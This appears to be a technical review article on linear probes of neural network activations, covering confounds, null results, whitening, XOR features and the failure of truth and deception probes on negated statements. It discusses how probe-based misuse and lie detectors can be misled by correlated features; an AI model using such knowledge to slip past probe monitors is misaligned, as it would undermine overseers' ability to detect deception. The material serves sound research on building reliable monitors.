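# Confounded features and null decoding results in neural network probing studies

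## What does a probe measure, and what are a confound and a null result?

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's internal states contain. A researcher picks a target feature of the input, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a word is a noun, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict that feature from the numbers the network computes while processing the input. If the probe predicts the target well on new inputs, researchers often conclude that the network represents it. If the probe predicts badly, they often conclude that the network does not. Either conclusion can be wrong, because a probe can succeed by using another feature that correlates with the target in the dataset, and it can fail even when the network represents the target.

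These errors also matter outside the laboratory. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the deployment of probes to detect misuse in the public versions of Gemini, Google's language model.

### Activations, layers and token positions

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of d numbers, where d can run to several thousand. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it, each layer adds something to the vector and keeps what was there before. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other tokens. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms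 each token's vector separately. Leaving out a normalisation step, the rule for layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the sum of the first two terms. The vectors h are the network's activations. A text of T tokens in a network with L layers yields T × L of them, so a probing study has to choose a layer and a token position. Some studies take the last token, because in most language models information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones and the last position is the only one that can draw on the whole text. Others average over all tokens.

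### One probe from start to finish

Google DeepMind's probe for cyberattacks is an example. It starts with a set of prompts, each labelled 1 if it asks for help with an attack and 0 if it is harmless. The researchers run every prompt through the language model and store the activations at one fixed layer near the middle. These activations are frozen, so training the probe doesn't change the language model, and the probe measures how well the layer already separates the two classes. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the name "probe" for such classifiers and built them the same way.

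The simplest common probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation vector x by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The trained w is a direction in the space of activations, and a text's score depends on how far its activations lie along that direction. The simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe scores a prompt of many tokens by averaging the scores of all its tokens. A threshold then turns the score into a decision, and a prompt that scores above it can trigger a safeguard.

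The last step is to measure the probe's performance on held-out texts, which were not used in training. A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred training texts perfectly even if the activations contain no information about the target, so a high score on those texts is not evidence of such information. Kramár and colleagues therefore put each prompt in only one of their training, validation and test sets.

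How new the test items must be depends on what the researcher wants to claim. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) discusses a classifier that tells from brain activity whether a person is looking at a cat or a dog. If researchers train it on responses to one cat picture and one dog picture and test it on new responses to the same two pictures, it should work even on signals from the retina, where any two different pictures produce different responses. To learn whether a brain region separates cats from dogs as categories, they would have to test the classifier with other cats and dogs.

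### Reading the score

Accuracy is the share of test texts that the probe labels correctly. It means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of guessing without using the activations. The chance level is 50% for two equally common classes, but it can be much higher when the classes are unequal. For example, if 90 of 100 prompts are harmless, labeling every prompt harmless gives 90% accuracy.

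AUC (area under the curve) avoids this problem. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two attacks receive scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless prompts receive 0.6 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in three of the four pairs of an attack and a harmless prompt, so the AUC is 0.75. The rule that calls everything harmless gives every prompt the same score, so its AUC is 0.5.

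With a small dataset, a probe's test score can depend heavily on which texts happen to fall in the training and test sets. Cross-validation divides the data into several parts, called folds, and trains a new probe for each fold on all the other folds. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) tests whether language models carry information about a prompt's level in Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scheme from education that runs from recalling facts to creating something new. The dataset has 1,128 prompts, 188 for each level. In each of six rounds, a probe trains on 940 prompts and predicts the levels of the remaining 188, so every prompt gets exactly one prediction from a probe that was not trained on it. The chance level is one in six, about 17%. The study repeats this procedure at each layer.

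### Confounds and null results

A confound is a feature that correlates with the target in the dataset and could produce the probe's result by itself. For example, a man claims he can taste whether a wine is expensive. In his test, all the expensive bottles have corks, all the cheap ones have screw caps, and he can see the bottles. He gets them all right, but the test doesn't show whether he can taste the difference, because he could have judged by the closures alone.

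Word identity is a confound in many language studies. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a hypothetical probe that predicts the grammatical category of words, such as noun or verb, with 85% accuracy. Many words nearly always belong to the same category, so the probe could reach a high score by identifying the word, even if the network did not represent grammatical category separately. A confound can account for more of a probe's score when it correlates more closely with the target in the dataset.

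A null result is probe performance that cannot be distinguished from the chosen baseline. The baseline is often chance level, but it can also be, for example, the score of a probe on an untrained network. After a null result, it remains possible that the network does not represent the feature, that it represents the feature in a form this probe cannot detect, or that the feature is represented in activations that were not probed.

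Chance-level probe accuracy can likewise have several explanations, including too little data, the wrong layer, or a format the probe cannot read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives an example of the last, in which a nonlinear probe recovered the syntactic structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. Barez and colleagues therefore list "the accuracy is low, so the network does not encode the property" as an improper use of probing.

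### Three claims behind one score

Researchers use probe scores to support three claims of increasing strength: that the target can be predicted from the activations, that the network represents the target, and that the network uses it.

Prediction is the easiest to establish. A held-out score reliably above chance is enough, at least for texts like those in the dataset. It shows that the activations and the target share mutual information, meaning that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information is easy to find. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, recall a standing objection in neuroscience, known as "decoding from the retina", that a flexible enough classifier could identify objects from retinal signals, although the retina does not recognise objects. Hewitt (2019), in the blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, makes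 the same point about cameras. A classifier can label a camera's photographs, but this does not mean that the camera has learned to classify images.

Accurate prediction is enough for some uses of a probe. A monitor for dangerous requests only has to flag the right ones, so it can rely on a confound as long as the confound also correlates with danger in the requests that users send.

Saying that the network represents the target is a stronger claim, and authors disagree about how much stronger. Probing papers usually mean that the activations carry the target itself, not only something correlated with it, in a form that later layers could read. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust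 behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink in stock at the printing works. A traveller uses the map to navigate the streets but not to do anything involving the ink, so on Yetman's account the map represents only the streets. This standard makes use part of representation, whereas the weaker reading keeps the two separate. The weaker reading is more convenient for probing because a probe score bears very differently on representation and use.

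On either reading, the score does not measure importance. *Beyond Decodability* recovered the speaker's identity from the speech model wav2vec2-base with 94.5% accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%. Each figure comes from the best layer and weights all classes equally. The gap does not show that speaker identity shapes more of the model's activations than speech sounds do.

A researcher has to intervene on the activations to show that the network uses the target. Amnesic probing deletes the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction and measures whether the network's output changes. Activation patching copies that part from one input into the processing of another. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies interventions to a probe for true and false statements and finds that the components best aligned with the probe's direction need not be the ones that drive the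 model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged output does not prove that the network ignores the information, since a second copy may exist elsewhere in the network.

### The decoder's dictum

Probing came to machine learning from brain imaging, where it is called decoding. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Older analyses averaged the signal over a whole region or looked at one voxel at a time. In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues compared patterns across many voxels while people looked at faces, houses and other objects. The patterns distinguished faces even when the researchers left out the region that many then regarded as the brain's specialised face module. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* treats this study as the start of decoding. *The Decoding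 Toolbox (TDT)* uses the study's data to check its software, training on eleven of the twelve scanning runs and testing on the twelfth. Around 2016 several groups applied the idea of decoding to artificial networks.

The method came with a habit of inference that Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the decoder's dictum: if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They first explain why it is attractive. A brain region that represents information must pass it on, so other neurons must be able to read it. A neuron computes roughly a weighted sum of its inputs, and so does a linear classifier. If the classifier can read the information, a neuron could too, so the information is in a format the brain can use.

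Ritchie and colleagues reject the final step. A linear classifier may resemble a neuron, but it is also "informationally greedy", meaning that it finds whatever weighted sum separates the conditions, whether or not the brain relies on anything similar. Their main case is the primary visual cortex, V1, where researchers can decode the orientation of a striped pattern. V1 does represent orientation, but in columns of cells too fine for a voxel to resolve, so it is unclear which signal the classifier uses. The signal might come from an uneven sampling of the columns, a bias in the way V1 maps the visual field, or a response to the edges of the pattern. The dictum's conclusion is correct in this case, but the decoding may still rest on an artefact.

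Trusting only the regions with the best decoding scores can still mislead. In one fMRI study, classifiers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5/MT+, although V5/MT+ is the region specialised for motion. Ritchie and colleagues do not reject decoding, but they ask for further evidence that a result depends on information the brain itself uses.

Part of this critique is weaker for artificial networks. Researchers can read every activation exactly, so voxels don't blur the data. The case for linear reading is also more concrete, since both the attention and MLP parts of a transformer layer begin by taking weighted sums of the activations. But Ivanova and colleagues caution that each layer as a whole is nonlinear, so a linear probe may poorly approximate what later layers can read. The problem of greed still applies in full, because a probe learns its weights from the researcher's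 labels, and nothing in its training ties those weights to the ones the network applies to the same activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for features without labels. An SAE is a separate network trained to reconstruct the activations of the network under study. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a vector z, which is often several times longer than h and has nearly all its entries at zero. Its decoder multiplies each entry of z by its own direction and sums the results to produce an approximation ĥ. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty that keeps most entries at zero. This design is based on the assumption that activations are approximately sums of a few directions from a large set, with each direction standing for one concept.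 To find out what an entry of z, called a latent, stands for, a researcher or an automated system collects the texts that activate it most and looks for what they have in common.

### Correlations in two different datasets

The network learned from its training data, usually an enormous collection of text, while the probe learns from a much smaller labelled dataset that a researcher put together. Correlations in these two datasets have different consequences.

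Suppose praise came with exclamation marks in every review a network was trained on. The network might then form a single feature for both, and the correlation would partly explain what that feature represents. Training data do shape networks in this way. Barez and colleagues report that language models learn words in an order that depends mainly on word frequency, and that filtering the training data removed selected knowledge from models with 6.9 billion parameters. Positive reviews without exclamation marks, or negative reviews with them, can reveal such a merger, but no choice of reviews for the probe can undo it.

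Now suppose the network learned from ordinary text and represents praise and punctuation separately, but the researcher's 500 labelled reviews happen to pair them every time. The probe can score perfectly by reading punctuation alone, so its score doesn't show how the network represents praise. The problem lies in the reviews, and the researcher can fix it by collecting different ones. Confounding in probing studies is mainly this kind of problem.

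## How can a probe succeed by reading a correlated feature?

In the review example, praise and exclamation marks always appeared together. Most confounds are weaker and agree with the target in most texts but not all, yet they can still produce a high score.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 reviews, half positive and half negative. Let the target z be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and let the confound c be +1 for a review with exclamation marks and −1 for one without.

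| | Exclamation marks (c = +1) | None (c = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (z = +1) | 450 | 50 |
| Negative (z = −1) | 50 | 450 |

Each combination of values is a cell of the dataset. In the two cells with 450 reviews, the confound agrees with the target. In the two cells with 50 reviews, called conflict cells, the confound takes the value that usually goes with the opposite target value.

A probe that reads only c labels a review positive whenever it has exclamation marks. It gets 900 of the 1,000 reviews right, an overall accuracy of 90%. But it gets every review in the conflict cells wrong, so its accuracy averaged over the four cells is 50%, no better than guessing. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish this probe from one that reads only the target but errs on one review in ten in every cell. The second probe's overall accuracy is also 90%, but it is 90% accurate in the conflict cells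 too.

Testing on held-out reviews doesn't reveal that the probe reads only punctuation, because a random split leaves the same correlation in the test set. AUC doesn't reveal it either. The probability that a random positive review has exclamation marks and a random negative one lacks them is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The two reviews tie with probability 0.18, so the probe has an AUC of 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

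The conflict cells separate the two probes, but they are small. If the researcher holds out a fifth of the reviews, only about 20 of the held-out reviews come from conflict cells. That is enough to tell 0% accuracy from 90%, but not 80% from 90% with any confidence.

### How much accuracy can a confound supply?

The same calculation works for features with more than two values. For each value of c, the best guess is the value of z that most often goes with it. The best accuracy that a probe can reach from c alone is therefore

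A = Σ_c max_z P(z, c),

where P(z, c) is the share of texts with that combination of values. For the reviews, this gives 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90.

A confound can also take many values, as word identity does in the hypothetical noun and verb probe from *Beyond Decodability*. Suppose a dataset contains 100 occurrences of three words. "House" is a noun 28 times and a verb twice, "run" is a noun 10 times and a verb 25 times, and "walk" is a noun 12 times and a verb 23 times. Nouns and verbs are equally common, so chance is 50%. A probe that only identifies the word can reach 28 + 25 + 23 = 76% by guessing each word's more common part of speech.

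Several confounds can also act together. To find their joint ceiling, the researcher treats each combination of their values, such as "long review with exclamation marks", as one value of c. This joint ceiling is at least as high as the ceiling for any one of the confounds. But with many combinations, some will occur only once in the dataset, and the formula always counts the guess for those as correct because the guess is the label of that one text. It is safer to choose the best guess for each value of c on the training texts and measure the accuracy of those guesses on held-out texts.

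The ceiling reaches 100% when the two features are aliased, meaning they are perfectly correlated in the dataset, so no analysis of that dataset can tell them apart. The conflict cells are then empty, and a probe could score perfectly by reading only the target, only the confound, or any mixture of the two.

A score between the ceiling and 100% shows that the probe reads something besides c, but not that it mostly reads the target.

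### What decides the probe's direction?

A probe usually reads a mixture of features, and a simple model of the activations shows what determines the proportions. Let the activation vector of a review be

h = z·u + c·v + noise.

The network represents the target along a vector u of length a and the confound along a perpendicular vector v of length b. The longer the vector, the further its feature moves the activations. The noise has variance σ² in every direction. The correlation between z and c is ρ. When the classes are equally common, ρ is the share of texts where z and c agree minus the share where they conflict, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the table of reviews.

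The simplest linear probe uses the difference between the mean activations of the two classes. Among positive reviews, the average of z is 1 and the average of c is ρ, so the mean activation is u + ρv. For negative reviews it is −u − ρv. The difference points along

u + ρv,

so the probe picks up the confound in proportion to its correlation with the target.

Linear discriminant analysis, an older statistical method, also takes into account how much the activations vary among texts of the same class. Within a class, z is fixed but c still varies, with variance 1 − ρ². The activations therefore have variance σ² + (1 − ρ²)b² along v and only σ² in every other direction. The method divides each part of the mean difference by the variance in its direction. After rescaling, the result is

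u + kv, with k = ρσ² / (σ² + (1 − ρ²)b²).

The weight k is smaller than ρ whenever the correlation is imperfect, because the variation of c within each class counts against it.

A probe's score for a review is the dot product of its direction and h. Since u and v are at right angles, the discriminant's score is a²z + kb²c plus noise, and the mean difference's score is a²z + ρb²c plus noise. If σ = 1, ρ = 0.8 and b = 3, then k = 0.8 / (1 + 0.36 × 9) ≈ 0.19, and the confound's weight in the discriminant's score is 1.7. The table below shows the results when the target is as strong as the confound (a = 3) and when it is much weaker (a = 1). The accuracies assume normally distributed noise.

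| Target strength and probe | Score, without noise | Agreeing cells | Conflict cells | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 3, discriminant | 9z + 1.7c | over 99.9% | 99% | 99.9% |
| a = 3, mean difference | 9z + 7.2c | over 99.9% | 68% | 97% |
| a = 1, discriminant | z + 1.7c | 99% | 27% | 92% |
| a = 1, mean difference | z + 7.2c | 99.9% | 1% | 90% |

With a strong target, the discriminant does well in every cell, while the mean difference misses about a third of the conflicting reviews. With a weak target, the confound outweighs the target in both probes. The discriminant's overall accuracy of 92% exceeds the 90% achievable from punctuation alone, so it must use some of the target, but it does worse than chance in the conflict cells.

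The discriminant is working correctly, because using the confound raises accuracy on this dataset to 92%, from the 84% that a probe reading only the weak target would score. On new reviews in which praise and punctuation are unrelated, the discriminant would score 63%, and the probe that reads only the target would still score 84%.

In this model, a very strong confound is more dangerous for the mean difference than for the discriminant. As b grows, the weight of c grows without limit in the mean difference's score, but in the discriminant's score it levels off at ρσ²/(1 − ρ²), which is about 2.2 here. For the discriminant, the correlation matters more than the confound's strength. If punctuation agreed with praise in 99% of the reviews instead of 90%, its weight in the discriminant's score would rise from 1.7 to 6.5.

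Most probes in language-model research use logistic regression, which makes a similar trade-off but with different weights. The discriminant uses the means and variances of all the training texts, while logistic regression depends most on the texts it misclassifies or only narrowly gets right.

The difference grows when a probe has enough weights to classify its whole training set perfectly. Once every example is classified correctly, scaling up all the weights always lowers the loss, so no finite set of weights is best. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) explains that the probe's direction then depends on the training algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent moves it towards the max-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. Adam, another common algorithm, leads to a clearly different direction.

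### Using a confound without any gain in accuracy

In the model above, the confound raised accuracy because noise obscured the target. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a max-margin probe can use a confound even when the target alone is enough for a perfect score.

For example, suppose each text has two activations, the first depending on the target and the second on the confound. Two positive texts lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two negative texts lie at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first activation classifies all four correctly, with the nearest texts at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A probe that weights both activations equally also classifies all four correctly, but every text is now 1.41 from the boundary. The max-margin classifier therefore gives the confound as much weight as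 the target. It misclassifies a new positive text at (0.9, −1), although the text's first activation is clearly positive.

The proof by Kumar and colleagues requires the confound to separate the two classes among the texts nearest to the boundary of the ideal probe, which uses only the target. In the example, these texts are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which the confound separates. The confound does not have to predict the target anywhere else. The proof also assumes that the target and the confound occupy separate coordinates, which makes the result stronger because it should be easy to read only the target in that case.

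Kumar and colleagues also tested probes on trained networks. One dataset was MultiNLI, which consists of pairs of sentences. The main task was to predict whether the second sentence contradicts the first, while the probes predicted whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "no" or "never". They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on the main task using only pairs without negation words, so tracking negation did not help with the task. Then they froze the model and trained probes for negation on several datasets that differed in κ, the share of pairs in which the contradiction and negation labels agree.

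At κ = 0.5, where the labels are unrelated, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, and it rose roughly in proportion to κ. This matches the formula for the ceiling, since a probe that reads only contradiction can reach an accuracy of κ. A second experiment gave the same result with artificial sentences, where the main task was to detect number words and the probe's target was sentence length.

The model may still have represented negation, since RoBERTa's original training included negation words throughout. The evidence that it did not is mainly the chance-level score at κ = 0.5, and a null result can have other causes. The main finding holds either way. The network stayed the same in all the tests, so the increase in accuracy must come from the datasets used for the probes. Correlation also raised the scores in an experiment where the target was present, with the probe scoring about 94.5%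 at κ = 0.5 and more at higher values.

Kumar and colleagues propose a "spuriousness score" to measure how far a probe depends on the confound. It compares the probe's accuracy in the conflict cells with that of a clean probe, which they train on texts that all have the same value of the confound:

ψ = |1 − (accuracy in conflict cells) / (clean probe's accuracy in conflict cells)|.

In the weak-target review example, the discriminant gets 27% of the conflicting reviews right and a probe that reads only the target gets 84%, so ψ is about 0.68. A probe that reads only punctuation has a ψ of 1. Kumar and colleagues checked ψ on classifiers for the artificial sentences, where they could change the confound in the text and watch the classifier's output. The correlation between ψ and this direct test was 0.83 in one setting and 0.95 in another. Calculating ψ requires labels for the confound, so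 it can't reveal a confound the researcher hasn't thought of.

### Detecting horses without training on horses

Researchers can show that a probe has learned some confounds without naming them. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did this with ResNet50, an image classifier. Their probes learn "concept activation vectors", directions in the activations that are supposed to stand for concepts such as "horse" or "car".

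For each concept, such as "horse", they first trained a standard probe on 50 images that contained it and 50 that did not. They then ran the probe on other images without the concept and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as positive. Next, they trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary negative images, so the second "horse" probe never saw an image of a horse labeled "horse". Finally, they tested both probes on the original task, using 100 new images with the concept and 100 without.

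Across 148 concepts, the standard probes scored an average of 81% and the probes trained on false positives scored an average of 74%, where chance was 50%. The two directions for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

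Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a large part of the standard probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations. In their visualisations, the probe for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, but much less after they removed the component it shared with the probe trained on false positives. The probe for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly because they show whether there is sky.

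The numbers may overstate the problem, however. The false positives came from the standard probe, so the procedure itself makes the two directions somewhat similar. A false positive may also share more than the background with real examples. A picture of a cow may partly activate whatever the network uses to recognise horses, and a probe trained on such pictures would then learn something about horses. The experiment shows that a probe can reach 74% accuracy without training on any examples of the concept, but it doesn't show how much of the standard probe's 81% comes from the background.

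These probes were also trained on little data. With only 50 images per class, all 148 concepts were perfectly separable in the training set, so many different directions could separate each concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried mean-difference probes, but these had directions close to those of the standard probes and produced nearly indistinguishable visualisations. Changing the type of linear probe was not enough to avoid the confounds, at least in this setting.

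### Which feature dominates when two are aliased?

When the target and the confound are aliased, ρ and k are both 1. The mean difference and the discriminant point in the same direction, u + v, and their score is a²z + b²c. In a conflict cell the two terms have opposite signs, so the score takes the sign of the term with the longer vector. The dataset has no texts in the conflict cells, so testing on it can't reveal this.

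An experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, tested which features dominate when two are correlated. It compared 37 features of text, including its language, its formality, whether it contains code and whether it contains a lie. Each pair of features gives four combinations, and the experimenters trained a classifier on two of them and tested it on the other two. For example, they trained one classifier to distinguish code with Spanish text from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and code with English text. It sorted the test texts by language, which showed that it had learned to recognise the language rather than the code.

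The experiment had 663 usable pairs of features. Each pair can be aliased in two ways (for example, Spanish can go with code or with prose), which gave 1,326 contests. A language model wrote the passages, and another checked that each had the intended features. Both classes drew on the same list of topics, so a probe could not use topic to tell them apart.

The experimenters gave each feature a single number, its "feature strength", so that the difference between two features' strengths predicts how strongly a classifier will favour one over the other. This resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. When they left out one pair at a time and predicted its result from all the others, they correctly identified the favoured feature in 96.5% of pairs with linear probes. If a probe favoured feature A over B and B over C, it also favoured A over C in 99.7% of cases.

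For probes, a feature's strength was approximately the distance between the mean activations for its two values. In the model above, that distance is twice the length of the feature's vector, so the result agrees with the derivation. Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and whether a text refers to its author as an AI were among the weakest. Probes for the features that matter most for safety are therefore especially likely to read a strong confound instead if their training data contain one.

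The ranking also changed from layer to layer. Language was strong in the early layers and strongest near the end, but fell sharply in the middle. The feature for whether a text argues for a thesis showed the opposite pattern. A confound that dominates a probe at one layer may therefore matter much less at another.

The experimenters told the model which feature to look for by putting an instruction before each passage, for instance to classify it by how many specific figures it contains. The instruction often worked when they fine-tuned the whole model as a classifier, but it barely changed the activations of the passage, so it had little effect on what a probe learned from them.

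An AI system did much of the work behind these findings. The experimenters reproduced the main numbers but did not review all the code in detail. They thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, but put the chance that the overall account is right at about 80%. Other models gave similar but not identical rankings.

### Whitening the activations

If probes favour features that move the activations a long way, one response is to put all directions on the same scale before training. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) study this approach in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. Whitening centres the activations, removes the correlations between them and rescales them so that every direction has a variance of 1. The researcher needs no labels for the confound and doesn't have to know that there is one.

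To see why it might help, recall that the max-margin classifier keeps the training examples as far as possible from the boundary. An equivalent description is that it looks for the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A feature with a large variance needs only a small weight to move the score, so it is cheap to use. Let λ_j be the variance of the activations along the j-th of their principal directions, and let s_j be the probe's weight on that direction after rescaling it to a variance of 1. The quantity that the classifier minimises is

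Σ_j s_j² / λ_j.

A direction with variance 25 can contribute as much to the probe's output as one with variance 1, with a penalty 25 times smaller. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on the squared size of the weights also favors high-variance directions. Whitening removes this bias by setting every variance λ_j to 1. It doesn't change the discriminant, which already corrects for the variance in each direction.

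Holstege and colleagues first tried this on simulated data with the same proportions as the table of reviews. The confound agreed with the target in 90% of 1,000 training examples, and its scale was five times as large. The data also contained many pure noise coordinates. The ordinary probe used the confound for most examples and used the noise to memorise the conflicting ones. It could therefore fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new conflicting examples. With whitening, the probe's accuracy was nearly perfect in every cell as long as there were fewer noise coordinates than training examples. With more noise coordinates, its accuracy fell but stayed well above the ordinary probe's.

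They also derive the weights that the whitened probe approaches as the number of examples and the still larger number of noise coordinates grow. If the target and the confound have the same scale, the ratio of the confound's weight to the target's is

ρσ² / (σ² + 1 − ρ²).

This is the discriminant's k for b = 1. Whitening therefore reduces the confound's weight, but not to zero. In the simulation both features were very clear (σ = 0.1), so the ratio is only about 0.02. With σ = 1 it would be 0.59. When the target is hard to read, the confound remains useful evidence, so a whitened probe still uses it.

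Holstege and colleagues got mixed results on real data when they measured accuracy in the worst cell on three standard benchmarks. On Waterbirds, where bird type correlates with the photograph's background, whitening raised this accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped significantly on CelebA, where hair colour correlates with gender. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where contradiction correlates with negation words.

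A likely reason is that whitening helps only if the confound has a larger variance than the target. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption, and it may not hold for the presence of negation words. If the target had the larger variance, whitening would remove its advantage. Whitening also requires estimating the variance in every direction, which is unreliable when there are few texts. It then greatly inflates directions with very little variance, including their noise, so Holstege and colleagues use a corrected estimate that limits the effect.

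### A feature that never varies

A feature that has the same value in every training text can still mislead a probe if the network represents combinations of features, even though the feature itself can't correlate with the target.

Suppose the researcher trains the probe only on film reviews and later applies it to reviews of household products. The feature "positive XOR about a product" is true when exactly one of its two parts is true (XOR is short for "exclusive or"). For film reviews, "about a product" is always false, so the XOR is true exactly when the review is positive. It is therefore aliased with the target in the training data. For product reviews, the XOR is true exactly when the review is negative.

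If the network has a direction for this XOR, the probe will use it. Let a again be the length of the target's vector, and let e be the length of the XOR's vector. The score is (a² + e²)z plus noise on film reviews, where the two features add, and (a² − e²)z plus noise on product reviews, where they oppose each other. If the two vectors are equally long, the score on product reviews is only noise, and accuracy there falls to 50%.

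This would be a serious problem, because training and test texts nearly always differ in some feature that was constant during training. But a network doesn't automatically represent such combinations. If it represents features A and B along separate directions, a linear probe can also read "A and B" and "A or B", but it can't read "A XOR B" with more than 75% accuracy when the four combinations of values are equally common. To do better, the probe needs a further direction that the network has computed.

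Experiments with the language model LLaMA-2-13B found such directions even for a feature with no obvious use to the model. The inputs were statements like "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and their negations, half of them preceded by "Alice:" and half by "Bob:". Linear probes on the last token's activations at layer 14 almost perfectly predicted the XOR of "the statement begins with Alice" and "the statement contains the word not", which is true when exactly one of the two is true.

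When the experimenter shuffled the model's weights, probes could still read the name and the word "not", but their accuracy for the XOR did not exceed 75%, so the XOR depends on something the model learned in training. It is unclear how general this finding is. In preliminary results from an attempt to repeat it with product reviews and a different model, probes reached over 90% accuracy for each feature separately but at most 75% for their XOR, which is the accuracy a probe could achieve without an XOR direction.

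If XOR directions are common and as strong as other directions, probes should fail whenever a constant feature changes, but, puzzlingly, they often don't. In the same experiments, a probe for true statements trained on statements with "Alice:" worked well on those with "Bob:".

The best available explanation is that basic features are more salient than their combinations, meaning they move the activations further. With a = 3, e = 1 and σ = 1, the score is 10z on film reviews and 8z on product reviews, and accuracy falls only from 99.9% to 99.4%. Data from LLaMA-2-13B fit this explanation. The name and the word "not" appeared among the three directions along which the activations varied most, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

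Combinations may be weaker because training devotes less of the network's capacity to them, since they do less to improve its predictions. Or they may be by-products. For example, if the same attention heads carry information about two features, each feature may be represented slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can detect that difference.

Neither reason guarantees that every combination is weak. If e were 2.5 instead of 1, accuracy on product reviews would be only 76%. Some combinations are also meaningful in themselves. In the statements about cities, "true XOR contains not" holds exactly when the city is in the country, which would be useful for a language model to represent. This may be why probes for truth transferred much less well from plain statements to negated ones than from "Alice:" to "Bob:".

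Varying the constant feature in the training data weakens the alias, and a small share of texts in which it differs can be enough. Suppose a tenth of the training reviews in each class are about products. The XOR then agrees with the target in 90% of the reviews, which is the correlation from the first table. If both vectors have length 3, the XOR's weight in the discriminant's score falls from 9 to 1.7, while the target's weight stays at 9, and accuracy on product reviews rises from 50% to 99%. In a crossed design, where product reviews make up half of each class, the correlation and the XOR's weight are both zero.

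## How have confounds misled probes for truth and deception?

Truth is hard to probe for because many other features correlate with it. True statements tend to be more familiar, more probable as text and more widely believed than false ones, and a chatbot that follows its instructions mostly produces true statements. Since 2023, researchers have found these confounds, usually by building datasets that broke a correlation found in earlier ones.

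### Negated statements

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained some of the first truth probes for language models, using 6,084 true and false statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", on six topics. Each probe was a small neural network trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it could not succeed by picking up facts about a single topic. The probes did well on the new topics.

Collin Burns and colleagues developed a method that needs no truth labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the probe gives the two sentences the probabilities p₊ and p₋, training minimises

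(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term of the CCS loss is zero when the probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The second term rules out the easy solution of answering 0.5 every time. CCS probes often reached over 80% accuracy, but they reached only 62% on GPT-J, the one model in the study with the same basic design as GPT and LLaMA.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both methods on LLaMA-30b. For the method with labels, they used Azaria and Mitchell's topics plus a dataset about capital cities, and trained probes at three late layers. These probes scored between 69% and 97% on topics left out of training. They then negated statements from two of the datasets, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so chance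 was about 50%.

| Topic | Plain statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Five of the six probes did worse than chance on the negated statements. The extra training included the plain versions of the test statements and negated statements from the other topic, but accuracy stayed low.

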